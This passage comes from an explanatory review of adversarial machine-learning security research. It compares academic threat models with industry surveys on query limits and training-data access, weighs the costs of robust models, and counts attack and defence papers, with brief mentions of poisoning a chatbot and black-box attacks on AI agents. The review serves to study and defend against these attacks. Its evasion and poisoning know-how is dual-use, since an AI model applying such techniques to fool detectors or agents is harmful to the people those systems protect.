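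Of the 88 papers, 63% used images as test data, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. The true share is probably slightly higher, since their own list marks five papers as using malware data and two as using phishing data, which already makes 8%. Nearly 80% of the papers studied a single model with no other components. About 20% tested a system in real use, but none of these systems was *invisible*, the paper's term for a system whose ordinary users may not know whether, when or why it acted. The phishing company's detector was invisible, and so are most intrusion detectors.

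Some research practices were improving. The share of papers without public code fell from 75% in 2019 to 35% in 2021, and the share that measured some kind of cost, usually queries or lost accuracy, rose from under 30% to over 60%. The three papers that gave prices counted only expenses, such as a few hundred dollars for a projector. None of the measurements included human effort, according to Apruzzese and colleagues.

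The papers also labelled attackers inconsistently. Some white-box attackers knew the training data and others did not, and one paper's grey-box attacker matched another's white-box attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues propose dropping these labels and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component.

This belongs to the first of their four positions, that a threat model must cover the whole system. An attacker who knows a model perfectly but nothing about the preprocessing in front of it has only limited knowledge of the system. Researchers also should not assume that an attacker can feed arbitrary numbers into a model unless the rest of the system allows it, and many of the network experiments would not meet this condition.

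The second position is that threat models must include costs for both sides. The defender estimates how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost. Likelihood and damage together give the risk, which the defender weighs against the price of a countermeasure. Costs should include working time, which researchers could estimate roughly from the dates of changes to an attack's source code. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss. If ransomware gets past a scanner and the customer pays, the attacker gains the ransom but the scanner's maker may lose very little, so the maker's incentive to prevent the attack may be smaller than the damage.

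The other two positions call for companies to work with researchers, and for researchers to release code without fear of blame for mistakes. The Android retest shows the value of releasing code, because Scano and colleagues could find and repair the faults in the 2020 attack only by running its code.

Apruzzese and colleagues also welcome defences aimed at attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are common. One of the paper's reviewers considered it reasonable for a defence to assume that an attacker can only submit queries, but not for it to depend on the attacker never having heard of it. Gmail's secret key meets the reviewer's standard, because its designers tested it against attackers who knew how the defence worked but did not have the key.

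### What practitioners report

Surveys from 2020 to 2022 found little concern about adversarial attacks in industry. Apruzzese and colleagues describe one survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to respond to these attacks and worried mainly about poisoning. Only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to making models harder to fool.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry whether outsiders could reach the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack: poisoning, hidden triggers, evasion, copying a model, and two that extract information about the training data. Each kind was possible against at least some of the systems, with white-box evasion possible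 against 4.1% and black-box evasion against 34.6%.

Studies often assumed that the attacker had more access than these systems would allow. The table compares the number of queries respondents allowed with the number that 11 published black-box evasion attacks needed. About 19% of respondents did not answer.

| Queries an outsider can submit | Respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
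| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a middle range of query limits that is rare in practice. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where there is no limit, and about 24% of respondents allowed at least that many. But a company can easily add a limit, so Grosse and colleagues advise against assuming there will be none.

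Researchers also tended to assume that attackers had more access to training data than is likely in practice. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 altered 10% to 30% of the data, while 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to theirs. Attackers could still tamper with some closed data at its source, because at least 42% of the respondents who kept their data closed had taken some of it from public sources. The poisoning experiments on malware detectors were more realistic, because most altered less than 7% of the data and anti-malware companies do collect files from open services.

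Only 13.7% of participants worked for cybersecurity companies, so the percentages may not apply to antivirus products or phishing filters. The answers also reflect how much access companies believe they give, which may be less than outsiders can get. For example, Cylance would presumably have described its encrypted model as closed, but outsiders extracted it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real threat may be greater than the answers suggest.

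Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but gave them no access to the outputs, the model or the training data. An intruder facing a network detector is in much the same position, and a transfer attack is one of the few options left. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) ran about 13,000 tests of how well such attacks work when the attacker has to guess how the target was trained. The attacks were less successful when the surrogate model differed from the target in data source, design or balance between the two classes. The tests used pictures, such as cats and dogs, so the size of the effect may differ for malware. But an outsider attacking a malware detector would normally also have to guess what share of the vendor's training files is malicious. Simple ways of obscuring a picture were also effective, which fits the blurred and cropped logos that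 real phishers used.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned 12 professionals for the industry side, while the academic side consisted of 15 students interested in security. Despite its title, the study does not compare the two groups' views of the same threats, because the students mainly tried out two teaching exercises, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot.

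Five of the 12 professionals had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five said poisoning best described how someone might attack one, and two chose altered inputs. Kakkad and colleagues report that people with a background in security were more concerned about such attacks. However, they ran six statistical tests on 12 people, and only one result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. In the much larger survey by Grosse and colleagues, knowledge of AI security had no measurable influence on how much access a system gave to outsiders.

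### Do defenders need robust models?

A *robust* model is one that attackers cannot easily fool, usually because its developers used adversarial training. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies can do without one. Their case starts from a comparison of errors. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, attacks make up a share p of its inputs, and every attack succeeds. A robust model makes only its usual number of errors on attacks, but its accuracy is lower by z. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

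z = A · p

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust version is worthwhile only if it loses no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Adversarial training with ten altered bytes lowered Magika's accuracy from 99% to 97%. By this formula, it would have been worthwhile only if about 2% of all files were attacks, or some six billion a week at Gmail's volume. The formula also leaves out the computing needed for training, which can be 100 to 1,000 times as much for a robust model.

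The assumption of equal costs matters a great deal, though. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same comparison gives

z = k · A · p / (1 − p + k · p)

With k = 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model could lose 8.7 percentage points and still break even. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that will not help recover it.

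They therefore also rely on the argument that cheaper measures can make attacks less likely or less useful. A company can require users to identify themselves or pay before they get predictions, retrain its model so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of verdicts. It can also guard against poisoning by cryptographically signing each file and its label, so that any later change is obvious. Signing would not stop the attacks on malware feeds, because those files are altered, and may be mislabeled, before they arrive.

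Raff and colleagues consider white-box attacks mostly impractical, because anyone with that much access has easier ways to do harm. They make exceptions for companies that have already suffered a data theft and for models that ship to users. In the Cylance case, they call robust methods "one of the only viable options". The second exception also applies to Chrome, and Gmail's published model nearly fits it. Their general advice is therefore weakest for the three deployed products that researchers attacked with this much knowledge. Google's fix for Gmail still supports part of their argument, because it took away the attacker's copy of the model instead of relying on adversarial training.

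Researchers who test the worst case answer that doing so reveals weaknesses before attackers find them. In the Twitter discussion with Sophos staff, recorded by Apruzzese and colleagues, Biggio agreed that norms are of little use for malware. But he argued that an automated search through realistic changes could find blind spots even in complex systems, and that people should know when a model has not learned what they expected. In the Gmail study, for example, full knowledge of the model led the researchers to a weakness that Google then addressed.

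Worst-case tests can also cover the whole system around a model. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. The weaknesses they found were often in the code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. Even attackers with complete knowledge seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so Evtimov and colleagues suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. That would do little against an attacker who can practise on a copy of the system. Their experience supports worst-case testing, but not the idea that making the model robust is the usual remedy. In the 2025 version of their paper, Raff and colleagues also call for benchmarks that cover entire systems.

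### How far research has moved since 2021

The review of 88 papers ends in 2021, and newer counts measure other things. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified 1,162 papers cited in 16 review articles, with publication dates up to 2025. Of these, 644 were about attacks and 518 about defences. At the four conferences that Apruzzese and colleagues had examined, there were about 2 to 3.5 times as many attack papers as defence papers. These ratios depend on which reviews were chosen, and one review, on black-box attacks, cites 34 times as many attack papers as defence papers. The ratios also don't measure how realistic the attacks were.

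Zhang adds that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold up against many models and adaptive attackers. In the security cases, researchers also often tested attacks under favourable conditions, but they tested several defences, such as blurring screenshots of phishing pages, only against attacks that weren't designed to get around them.

Researchers have made the clearest progress in producing valid objects. Those studying Android first flipped entries in a list of features, then built apps, and later compared what the apps did before and after the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies on tabular data and found that 23 examined whether altered inputs could exist in practice. But some 2026 papers on intrusion detection and phishing still changed only feature values, and the researchers who added cover stories to Windows malware did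 not run the altered programs.

Only six of the same 53 studies focused on black-box attackers, who know little about the target. Such attackers are much more common in research on AI agents, which are language models that can take actions through other software. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counted 77 papers on threats that state the attacker's access. Of these, 51.9% assume a black-box attacker and a further 27.3% require no access to the model at all. The survey attributes this partly to convenience, since black-box attacks need neither a model's weights nor special equipment. Studies may therefore assume an attacker with little access because that was easy to test.

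Query budgets have fallen. DroidBreaker needed at most 40 queries per app, and the study of 11 antivirus products needed about 67 per file. Both would fit within the limit of 100 that Grosse and colleagues recommend aiming for. However, DroidBreaker received exact scores, which many products do not reveal, and vendors had no chance to react during the antivirus study.

More studies now attack whole pipelines, including those on OBELISK, DynaPhish and Gmail, although the Gmail test used a single PDF. Most of the network experiments still tested a detector alone, without the staff who read its alerts.

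Researchers have given the least attention to how much human work an attack takes. The 2026 list of the effort needed to change phishing sites uses estimated units, and the figure of 10.7 minutes per page for the attack on Chrome excludes the work of extracting and rebuilding the model. The phishing contest comes closest to measuring people's time, but its only evidence is the dates of submissions.
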